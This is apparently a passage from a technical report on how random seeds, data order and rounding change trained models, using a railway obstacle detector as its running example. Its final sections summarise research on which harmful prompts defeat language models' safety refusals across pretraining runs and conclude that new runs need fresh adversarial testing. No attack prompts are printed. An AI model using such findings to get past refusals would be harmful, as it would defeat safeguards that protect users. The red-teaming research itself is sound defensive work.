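A developer who controls only the first few steps will still see variation between runs, because ordinary training keeps adding new randomness. Kwok and colleagues, by contrast, made only one change. When Summers and Dinneen kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let a source of randomness vary, the final accuracies were spread almost as widely as when it varied from the start.

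### Why the sources do not add up

In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 experiment, the sources of randomness did not make separate contributions to the variation in final accuracy. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for rounding. If the contributions were separate, their variances would add, and the standard deviation with everything varying at once would be 0.47 points, but Summers and Dinneen measured 0.26.

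Two coins reproduce this pattern. Suppose one coin stands for the starting weights and the other for the data order, and a run turns out well if both show the same face. If the first coin is fixed and the second is tossed, a run turns out well half the time. The same is true if the second is fixed and the first is tossed, or if both are tossed, so tossing either coin alone produces as much variation as tossing both.

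For two independent sources A and B, statisticians split the variance of the score into three parts:

total variance = V_A + V_B + V_AB

V_A is the variance due to A alone, V_B is the variance due to B alone, and V_AB is the variance that depends on their combination. Varying only A gives V_A + V_AB on average, so adding this to the result of varying only B counts V_AB twice. In the coin example, V_A and V_B are zero, and all the variance is V_AB.

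The same formula helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about which source matters most. Some researchers vary one source and fix the rest, which measures V_A + V_AB. Others fix one source and let the rest vary, which lowers the variance by only V_A. In the coin example, the first method makes the starting weights look all-important, and the second makes them look irrelevant.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) lists some of the conflicting results. Fort et al. (2019) found that data order mattered less than the starting weights, but their step size was smaller than optimal. Bhojanapalli et al. (2021) found that fixing the starting weights made predictions more consistent, while fixing the data order had no effect.

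Jordan repeated the work of Summers and Dinneen and found that how much the source of randomness matters also depends on the length of training. After 4 epochs on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.45 points when all the seeds varied and 0.38 when only the starting weights varied. After 64 epochs, the two figures were 0.160 and 0.158, from 4,000 runs each. Jordan also multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001. In short training runs, this led to disagreement on 7.0% to 7.5% of predictions, compared with about 8.5% for a completely new seed. After 128 epochs, the figures were almost equal, at 5.14% and 5.19%. Short training ends before a small change has had its full effect, so the size of the change still matters.

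### Measured shares

A source's measured share therefore applies only to the network, training length and score used. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) gives the broadest comparison. It covers five tasks, including image classification, image segmentation and predicting how molecules bind, with 200 training runs for each source. Bootstrapping the data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as data order. Developers often choose settings such as the step size by an automatic search, which can also be random, and repeating the search added about as much variance as changing the starting weights.

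The large share of variance attributed to the data may overstate how much p(h) itself varies with the data. Bouthillier and colleagues tested each model on the examples left out of its bootstrap sample, so the test set changed along with the training set. They found that the test set's limited size could account for most of this variance. Jordan found a similar overstatement when only the seed changed.

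Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, separated the sources for an image generator. They scored it by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and the average was 34.74. The spread is the standard deviation between training runs:

| What varied between runs | Spread of FID |
|---|---|
| Starting weights, data order and injected noise | 0.438 |
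| Injected noise only | 0.336 |
| Starting weights only | 0.294 |
| Data order only | 0.221 |
| Nothing but rounding (same seed) | 0.047 |

Generating new images from one trained network gave a spread of 0.137, less than a third of the spread from retraining. Changing the data order usually made little difference but occasionally produced a distinctly bad run. This pattern matters for safety, but a standard deviation does not make it clear.

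The standard deviations from the three separate sources combine to 0.50 (the root of their summed squares), 14% more than the measured 0.438. Dufour and colleagues conclude that the sources' effects overlap. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because a standard deviation estimated from 25 runs has a standard error of about 14%. The CIFAR-10 results are much stronger evidence, with corresponding figures of 0.47 and 0.26.

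The main conflict between the two experiments is over rounding, which produced nearly all the variation for Summers and Dinneen but about a tenth of the spread here. The weights of the 24 networks trained from the same seed still typically differed by 5% to 6%. FID describes a whole set of images, so two networks can get the same score while drawing different pictures. Rounding therefore hardly affects FID here, but it may still affect individual outputs.

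Starting weights and data order also had similar effects in work on language models. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) cites 2020 experiments in which Dodge and colleagues trained the language model BERT further on new tasks and found that changing either one affected performance significantly and by a similar amount. In the 2025 paper's own experiments, the two also mattered about equally on unfamiliar inputs.

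### Making a run repeatable

Developers can make a run repeat exactly if they fix every seed and use deterministic kernels, which always add numbers in the same order. In *DeepSeek-V4*, for example, each processing unit collects its part of a gradient in a separate buffer, and the program adds the buffers in a set order. Engineers value exact repeatability mainly for debugging, since they can replay a run in which the loss suddenly jumped.

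Making training deterministic slows it down less than it used to. Qiang and colleagues report that deterministic mode slowed one important step in training language models by up to 37.9%, and that their scheduling made that step up to 1.28 times faster. With the deterministic kernels of *FoldAttention* (2026), a complete training step for a billion-parameter model takes within 0.5% of the time it takes with nondeterministic kernels.

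Exact repetition also requires the same software and hardware. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, even with identical seeds. Controlling only part of the system achieves little. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites the conclusion that developers must manage nondeterminism at every level or not at all.

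A repeatable run is useful to an assessor because an independent party can repeat the training and confirm that the documented data and code produced the model on the train. But repetition does not make the model safer. If the developers write seed 42 into the procedure, they get the same model with the same failures every time, and nobody chose 42 because it leads to few failures. If they then add one image or change the GPU, seed 42 can produce a model that differs from the old one about as much as a model trained with a new seed would.

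Developers can even train a model without a random seed. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026), fixed mathematical functions set the starting weights, and a rule based on the golden ratio sets the order of the batches. Repeated runs produced identical models. Scores still varied depending on which part of the data was used for training. Their standard deviation was 0.012 with ordinary seeded shuffling and 0.031 with the golden-ratio rule. These estimates are rough, and the first comes from only three splits of the data, but they give no sign that removing the seed makes a model less dependent on its data.

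### Algorithms that return the same model from new data

A stronger requirement is that training should give the same model even when the developers collect the data again. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, defined this property, which researchers now call replicability. A learning algorithm A is ρ-replicable if

Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ

S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from the same distribution, and r is the string of random numbers that the algorithm uses. Both runs use the same r, so the seed is fixed and only the data differ.

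The basic technique is rounding on a randomly placed grid. Suppose two teams estimate the same quantity from separate samples and get 0.431 and 0.433. If both round to the midpoint of a cell 0.04 wide, they get the same answer unless a boundary between cells lies between their estimates. The shared random numbers shift the whole grid, so a boundary falls there with probability 0.002/0.04, or 5%. Rounding adds an error of up to 0.02. A finer grid reduces that error, but then the teams need more data to bring their estimates closer together. For estimates of this kind, Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that replicability multiplies the necessary sample size by about 1/ρ², ignoring constant factors, which is 400 for ρ = 0.05.

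The shared random numbers are essential because, on a fixed grid, the true value might lie exactly on a boundary. Each team would then land on either side about half the time, however much data it had. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and Stability in Learning*, prove that this difficulty is general. They consider algorithms that don't share random numbers and that, for every data distribution, must be accurate and return one particular predictor with probability at least s. For any learning problem where this is possible, the highest s that algorithms can reach or approach is 1/L, where L is the length of the shortest list of predictors that nearly always contains the algorithm's output.

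L is 2 for learning a threshold on a line, as on the fixed grid, and d for learning arbitrary yes-or-no labels on d points. With 100 points, no accurate algorithm can guarantee the same predictor more than 1% of the time, however much data it has. This limit also applies to deterministic algorithms, because they have no random numbers to share. High replicability on such problems is therefore achievable with a shared seed, but not by removing all randomness from training.

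None of this yet provides a replicable obstacle detector. Impagliazzo and colleagues give algorithms for simpler tasks, such as finding a median or separating two classes with a flat boundary. For the flat boundary, their proven data requirement grows as 1/ε^(28/9), where ε is the permitted error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth would take about 1,300 times as much data. If a replicable detector did exist, nearly every training run with the seed fixed would return the same model, so r(x) would be close to 0 or 1 for almost every obstacle. The assessor would still have to find out how often that model fails.

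## Whether some training runs are really better than others

Suppose a developer trains the same obstacle detector 20 times, changing only the seed, and tests every model on the same 2,000 images, some with an obstacle and some without. The best model makes 14 errors and the worst makes 26. The best model may have a lower p(h), in which case it should also make fewer errors on the line. But all 20 models may have the same p(h), and the best one may have made fewer errors only because of which images happened to be in this test.

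The variance that matters for safety is the between-run variance, which is the variance of p(h) across runs. The variance of the test scores is usually larger because a finite test adds noise.

### 240,000 networks

Jordan measured both for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths. Runs of the same length differed only in the random seed, and every network classified the same 10,000 test images. One of the four lengths was 0 epochs, which gave a baseline of untrained networks.

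| Training length | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Gap between best and worst run (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 epochs | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 epochs | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 | 1.4 |

(These figures differ a little from the ones in Jordan's comparison of random sources, which used a separate training program.)

After 64 epochs the average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds gave more than 95%, which means over 10% fewer errors than average. To find out whether such seeds are really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000. The first half represented the test a developer uses to pick a seed, and the second represented new data. After 4 epochs, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs this link had almost disappeared. The top quarter of networks on the first half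 were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was not above average on the second.

Jordan then looked at pairs of images. Of the 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% classified image 776 correctly and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of the networks would get both right. The actual share was 21.83%. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

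Two imaginary procedures show how p(h) depends on whether errors tend to occur together in the same run. In both, r(x) is 0.1 for every input, so the procedure failure rate is 10%. In the scattered procedure, each run fails on its own random tenth of the inputs, so every model has a p(h) very close to 10%. In the concentrated procedure, nine runs out of ten never fail and the remaining one fails on every input.

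### Estimating the between-run variance

Statisticians measure this tendency by the covariance. For two inputs x and x′ it is

Cov(x, x′) = share of runs that fail on both − r(x) r(x′)

and it is zero if the errors are independent. The between-run variance is the average covariance of two demands drawn independently from the operational profile. To see why, note that a model h fails on both demands with probability p(h)². The average of p(h)² over runs is therefore the average share of runs that fail on both. Subtracting the square of the procedure failure rate gives the variance of p(h) on one side and the average covariance on the other.

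A developer can estimate this average from the pairs of inputs in a test set. With n test inputs there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, but nobody has to go through them one by one. The variance of the test error is

variance of test error = (1/n²) × [Σ r(xᵢ)(1 − r(xᵢ)) + sum of the covariances of all pairs]

The first sum is the variance that would remain if all errors were independent. Solving for the average covariance gives Jordan's estimator:

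between-run variance ≈ n/(n − 1) × [variance of test error − (1/n²) Σ r(xᵢ)(1 − r(xᵢ))]

In words, the developer takes the observed variance of the scores and subtracts the part that independent errors explain. The correction factor n/(n − 1) hardly matters for a large test. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over random test sets. (Jordan's appendix also prints it as a sum over pairs, but that sum counts every pair twice and would double the result.)

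After 64 epochs, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points, and independent errors alone would have produced 0.145. The variances differ by 0.149² − 0.145², or about 0.0012, so real differences between the models had a standard deviation of about 0.034 (Jordan obtains 0.033 from unrounded figures). About 95% of the variance in the fully trained networks' scores was therefore noise from the test set. For networks trained for only 4 epochs, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 and independent errors would have produced 0.22, which leaves 0.52 for real differences.

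The estimate requires many runs because it is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. With 60,000 runs, the standard error of the between-run variance is roughly a tenth of the variance itself. With 100 runs, it would be about three times the variance, and the estimate could easily be negative. Enlarging the test set can require fewer resources than adding runs. With a million test images, 100 runs would be enough to measure a standard deviation of 0.033 points with a standard error of about a tenth of that value.

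A large change in the variance between runs can also barely show in the raw scores. When Jordan doubled the step size from its best value, the estimated between-run variance grew fivefold, but the standard deviation of the scores rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

### Why scores vary even when the models are equally good

Jordan traces the noise in the scores to class-wise calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. If the training procedure is calibrated, then among the images that 30% to 40% of the runs label "cat", 30% to 40% show cats. More exactly, among the inputs that a share q of the runs assign to class c, a share q belong to c, for every c and q.

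With two classes, calibration determines how large the noise is. Consider the images that a share q of the runs label "obstacle":

- A proportion q of them do show an obstacle. The share of runs that fail on these is 1 − q.
- The remaining 1 − q show a clear track. The share of runs that fail on these is q.

The average error rate on these images is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The variance r(x)(1 − r(x)) is q(1 − q) for both kinds of image, exactly half the error rate. Averaging over all images and dividing by n gives

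variance of test error ≈ procedure error rate / (2n)

if the between-run variance is small enough to ignore. For the 20 obstacle detectors, with an average error rate of 1% and 2,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points, or about three errors. Twenty models with exactly the same p(h) would typically range from about 14 to 26 errors. The developer's results therefore give no reason to prefer the best model.

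Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, each made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in a different way. The formula predicted the spread of scores almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). For more than two classes, calibration gives only a lower limit, which is the error rate divided by the product of n and the number of classes.

The binomial formula, p(1 − p)/n, gives nearly twice the variance when errors are rare. It describes how the score of one fixed model would vary across new test sets. If instead the test set stays the same and the model changes, an image that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, adds nothing to the variance.

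Calibration is a risky assumption in a safety argument because it rules out the most worrying failures, those that all runs share. If no run recognises a person lying between the rails, q is 0 for that image, but calibration requires that no image with q = 0 shows an obstacle. Real networks are only approximately calibrated, so such failures can still occur. The formula also counts missed obstacles and false alarms together. The estimator of the between-run variance requires neither calibration nor independent errors, and a developer can apply it to missed obstacles alone.

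### Training that sometimes goes wrong

Jordan found two situations in which runs do differ in quality. One is unstable fine-tuning (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a new task). Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The smaller model's scores, for BERT-base, had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation due to real differences between runs was only 0.21. For BERT-large, the overall standard deviation was 2.24 and the estimate for real differences was 2.08, so nearly all the spread came from real differences.

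In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four tasks. On the three tasks with little data, some runs collapsed and did about as well as always giving the most common answer. Only 0.0006% of the weights started at random values, and the rest came from the pretrained model.

A standard deviation describes such results badly. In Jordan's experiment, the accuracy of BERT-large could vary by more than 15 points between runs. If the runs fell into two groups 15 points apart, a standard deviation of 2.08 points would mean that about 2% had failed and the other 98% were equally good. An assessor would want to know which group the deployed model belongs to.

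Fine-tuning can still be unstable with much larger models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek, using three seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of 1,000 questions. They give each score a margin of 3.4 points for the choice of questions, which is too small to explain a gap of more than seven points. Part of the gap comes from formatting errors, because the weakest run left out the requested final line in 41% of its answers, compared with 3% and 10% in the others. Three runs are too few to show how often fine-tuning varies this much.

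### Test data unlike the training data

The other exception is more relevant to a railway, where the weather, the season and the line can all differ from those in the training images. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated the between-run standard deviation on five test sets:

| Test set | Between-run standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) |
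|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new collection meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, everyday objects in unusual positions | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, cartoons and other renderings | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 |

The networks were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, as on CIFAR-10. On drawings, the spread in accuracy was more than seven times as large, and Jordan calculates that a group of 50 runs would typically contain two that differ by more than one percentage point. Accuracy on drawings had almost no correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet, so the differences did not reflect general robustness. A developer who picks a run that handles snow well should therefore not expect it to handle fog well.

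The effect was far larger in a speech-recognition experiment. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech model on audiobook recordings six times, each with a different random seed. On other recordings from the same source, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, which has more varied speakers and recording conditions, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the best model on the audiobooks was the worst.

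Ginjala and colleagues also checked whether their test sets were too small, since a larger test reduces sampling noise but not real differences between models. They enlarged a test of different accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and measured the ratio of the worst-served group's error rate to the best-served group's. The standard deviation of this ratio between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22, even though the sampling uncertainty fell to about a ninth of its earlier value. Training on more varied speech, and about twice as much of it, reduced the effect of the seed but did not remove it.

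### Language models

For language models trained from scratch, the evidence comes from small numbers of runs. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. For comparison, the last column below adds the binomial standard deviation, which is the largest spread that independent errors can produce.

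| Test | Questions | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Binomial standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a description) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 0.37 |

On the first three tests, the runs differ much less than the binomial formula allows, as in Jordan's experiments. The HellaSwag scores also give a rough upper limit on the between-run standard deviation, because the variance of the scores overstates the between-run variance on average. Allowing for the small number of runs, that limit is about 0.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence if the scores are normally distributed. The exception is MMLU, on which the models were only guessing among four answers. A run that favours one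 letter would get many questions right or wrong together, which could explain the larger spread, but with ten runs the excess could also be chance.

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 runs of smaller models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They conclude that training is largely stable. But at the largest size, two of the ten runs had sudden jumps in training loss and ended with clearly lower accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for the true share of such runs is about 3% to 56%. They could recognise the two bad runs from statistics of the weights, but needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict them reliably. They report accuracy and agreement between seeds, but do not separate the variance between runs from the noise in the tests.

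Individual skills can vary much more between runs than overall accuracy does. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) retrained a language model with half a billion parameters 80 times on each mixture of data, each time giving part of the model new random weights. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the runs formed two groups. One group scored close to 0% because it had not learned to answer in the required form, and the other scored 25% (the result of guessing) or more. When questions made up over 20% of the data, all 80 runs learned the form. All runs of a model three times the size learned it with 10%. A larger share of exam questions or a larger model can therefore remove this variation, but a developer who trains once near the threshold cannot tell that another seed would have turned out differently. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly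 from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses the PolyPythias models and finds that some skills also appear suddenly, and at random times, within a single run.

Comparable figures for the largest models are missing mainly because of cost. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls it too expensive to repeat the training of large language models with new seeds, and instead measures how much the score varies among the last saved versions of the model from one run. This substitute would not show whether other runs of the same procedure end up in a different group.

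### Failures of one in 10,000

A between-run standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points would hardly matter against the obstacle detector's 1% target. But it is more than three times the failure rate allowed for a function at the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, which is 1 in 10,000 demands, or 0.01%.

This comparison shows that whether a spread is small depends on the budget, but it does not predict the spread of a model that good. Jordan's networks misclassify about 5.6% of images, so a standard deviation of 0.033 points is only 0.6% of their error rate. If the spread shrank in proportion to the error rate, a procedure that fails once in 10,000 demands would have a standard deviation of 6 in 10 million, and the choice of run would not matter. If the remaining failures came from a few rare situations that only some runs learn to handle, p(h) could be many times higher in one run than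 in another. We cannot tell from CIFAR-10 accuracy which of these would happen.

Suppose that one input in 10,000 shows a person lying between the rails, and that half of all runs miss every such person while the other half find them all. Half of the models then use up the entire budget of one in 10,000 on this situation alone. This gives p(h) a standard deviation of 0.005 percentage points, which would account for about 2% of the between-run variance that Jordan estimated. A test set of 10,000 images would contain about one such person, and the estimator needs a pair of such images, so it would usually miss the pattern. A developer who suspects this pattern should collect several hundred images of people lying on the track and compare the runs on those images.

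Several results suggest that variation of this kind is larger than averages show. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of models trained with different seeds converge less reliably for rare words than for frequent ones. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives an example with separate types of failure. Its 32-billion-parameter models learned to write programs, and the share of correct programs had a standard deviation between seeds of less than 0.5 percentage points. Yet in one setting, 17.3% of programs exceeded their resource limits, with a spread of 1.3 points.

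*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) reports the largest spread in a safety-related property. Le and Cao measured the share of images for which a verification program can prove that no small change to the pixels alters the network's answer. Ten networks for recognising handwritten digits had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Testing only 100 images per network would by itself produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points.

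The contrast with accuracy is partly a result of the design, because Le and Cao stopped training each network at 99.4% accuracy. The verification program also had a limit of five minutes per image, so a low share can mean that a network is hard to analyse rather than easy to mislead. Le and Cao repeated Jordan's split test with two halves of 50 images. For the digits, the two halves' results had a correlation above 0.96, so the differences between networks were real. For photographs of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.31.

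Two studies measured how often models behave unsafely. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained an image generator with five seeds on each of two data sets and counted the unsafe pictures among its outputs. The training seed explained 6% of the variance when 1.21% of the training images were unsafe, and 55% when none were. The generators failed often, producing unsafe pictures roughly 20% of the time. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models' safety refusals fail, and attributes 32% of the variance to the pretraining run and 49% to the choice of data.

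None of these experiments measures failure rates near one in 10,000, and such measurements seem to be missing for both image classifiers and language models. Making one would be laborious but possible. With a million labelled inputs, a model that fails once in 10,000 would fail about 100 times, with a binomial standard deviation of 10. If p(h) varied by half its average value from run to run, 20 runs would show it clearly. All the runs could share the same labelled inputs, so each additional run would require only training and the computing time for the test. The developer would also have to decide whether to collect new training data for each run. Jordan kept the data fixed, so the 0.033 points exclude any variation that a new data sample would add.

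## Training runs with equal scores that fail on different inputs

Two obstacle detectors can each miss 1% of obstacles but miss different ones. Suppose one misses people lying between the rails, the other misses fallen trees, and each situation makes up 1% of demands. Then p(h) is 1% for both. If every training run yields one of these two models, the between-run variance of p(h) is zero, and a tester who only counts misses sees no difference. The difference matters to an operator who wants to guard against the misses, because the operator would put up fences to keep people off the track for the first model and fell dangerous trees for the second.

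### Why the data leave the choice open

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

A detector with two weights shows how this happens. Let x₁ be 1 if an image contains the outline of a person, and x₂ be 1 if it contains a reflective vest. Everyone in the training images is a track worker in a vest, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The detector computes

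output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and reports a person if the output is above 0.5. The label is 1 for a person and 0 for a clear track, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fit the data perfectly. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). Both find every worker. For a trespasser without a vest, the output is w₁ alone, which is 0.7 in the first run and 0.2 in the second, so only the first run finds the trespasser.

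Adding images of people without vests would remove the ambiguity, but the developers would have to know that such images were missing. A network with millions of parameters can fit the same data in far more ways than a detector with two.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with failures caused by misleading patterns in the training data. They cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so training pushes every run towards using them, and r(x) is close to 1 for a cancer without a mark. With underspecification, r(x) lies between 0 and 1.

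### Early experiments

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. The runs were also tested on pairs with subject and object swapped, where, for example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%.

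The runs also made different mistakes on the ordinary sentences. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. On the other 2,763, or 28%, some runs were right and others wrong. A typical run made about 1,570 errors, so about a third of its errors were common to all the runs.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained 50 copies of a standard classifier on ImageNet, changing only the seed. The copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, but two copies gave different labels to 16% of the test images on average. They disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions.

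They also fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of these models were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type. A railway that replaces the cameras on its trains could have the same problem.

### Two rules that fit the same data

In the experiments above, nobody knew in advance which solutions the data allowed. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* uses a task with two known solutions. It trains 270 small networks to distinguish properly nested strings of parentheses, such as (()), from strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network can get a perfect score by checking either the nesting or whether the numbers are equal. The two rules disagree only on strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers in the wrong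 order, and the training data contained none of these.

All 270 networks classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On unfamiliar strings, accuracy measured by the nesting rule had one peak near 0%, for networks that counted, and a smaller one near 90%. Some of this spread came from settings the researchers also varied, such as the number of layers. But among networks with identical settings, changing only the starting weights or only the data order often changed accuracy by 10 percentage points or more, and in the most extreme case by over 90.

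Eighteen networks instead classified the unfamiliar strings by the first parenthesis alone. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, because it gets half of the second class wrong. Testing on familiar strings would therefore not reveal the rule, however many were used. The researchers suspect that it was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings.

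Looking inside the networks helped somewhat. Some had internal components that weighted parentheses according to their nesting, which the researchers could see on familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a component mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. The method missed about a third of the networks that followed the rule, and researchers had to know the two rules beforehand to use it.

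### Which requests defeat a language model's refusals

The most detailed evidence on a safety function comes from Chang and colleagues, who studied how language models refuse harmful requests. Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and in post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues asked whether a second pretraining run on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model that fails on the same requests.

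The researchers used 25 data recipes, each a particular way of selecting and filtering pretraining text. For each recipe, they took three existing one-billion-parameter models that had been pretrained with different seeds. They gave two copies of each model the same post-training, but with the examples in a different order, which produced 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 harmful prompts 20 times, and another language model judged which answers were refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals.

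To compare two models, the researchers calculated the correlation between their failure rates over all the prompts. With 20 answers, a true rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not reach a correlation of 1. A standard correction removes this noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of rates. The researchers estimated each reliability by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones.

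| What two models share, besides the safety data | Corrected correlation | Chance that a prompt defeating one model at least 9 times in 10 does the same to the other |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The data recipe, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Most of the loss comes from changing the pretraining run, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. The order of the three correlations was the same for all 25 recipes. The 75.0% in the first row is a better baseline than 100%, because with only 20 answers many prompts cross the nine-in-ten threshold by chance.

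A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because some prompts are hard for every model and others easy. Chang and colleagues could estimate this difficulty for 1,212 prompts and subtract it. The gap between models from one run and models from different runs of the same recipe then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. In a separate analysis, they matched models by their unadjusted failure rates. This identified a model's pretraining run among all 75 every time, even though the models compared had different post-training seeds. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, the method still found the right run 98% of the time.

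Reusing the seed did not reproduce the weak points. For one recipe, the researchers repeated a pretraining run twice with its original seed on their own hardware. Models from different runs in this set of three had an average correlation of 0.844, compared with 0.814 for that recipe with different seeds and 0.985 within one run. The two repeats differed from each other only through GPU rounding, and their correlation was 0.851. In further runs, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order had no detectable effect.

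The judging model often failed to recognise refusals. Its labels gave an average failure rate of 52.8%, which a human check lowered to 27.8%. If the judge made the same mistakes on similar answers from two related models, it would also exaggerate their agreement. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Their labels gave a gap in uncorrected correlation of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 from the judge's labels. The effect is probably real, but the wide interval leaves its size uncertain.

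### Lists of weak points and average rates

The data affects how often a model fails much more than it affects which prompts the model fails on. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and the remaining 19% to the post-training seed. The 95% intervals are wide: 12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the pretraining run.

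About half of the variance comes from chance, but the variance is small. By the judge's labels, a single model's average typically lies 3.4 percentage points from its recipe's average. If the overall rate is around 53%, knowing the recipe's average lets someone predict a new run's average to within about 7 points most of the time. This is too rough for comparing similar recipes. When the researchers picked one model from each of two recipes, the worse recipe looked better in 23.4% of cases.

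A list of a model's known weak points is therefore mainly evidence about the training run that produced that model. Suppose testers find 40 situations in which a detector misses an obstacle, and the operator adds a rule for each, such as a lower speed limit in fog. If the developers retrain the detector, some of the rules may become unnecessary, and the new detector may have weak points that no rule covers. The old list is still a good place to start testing. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that most often defeated one model and found that they defeated a model from another run of the same recipe only 7% less often. But a new model that passes the old tests may still have other weak points, and Chang and colleagues conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own adversarial testing.

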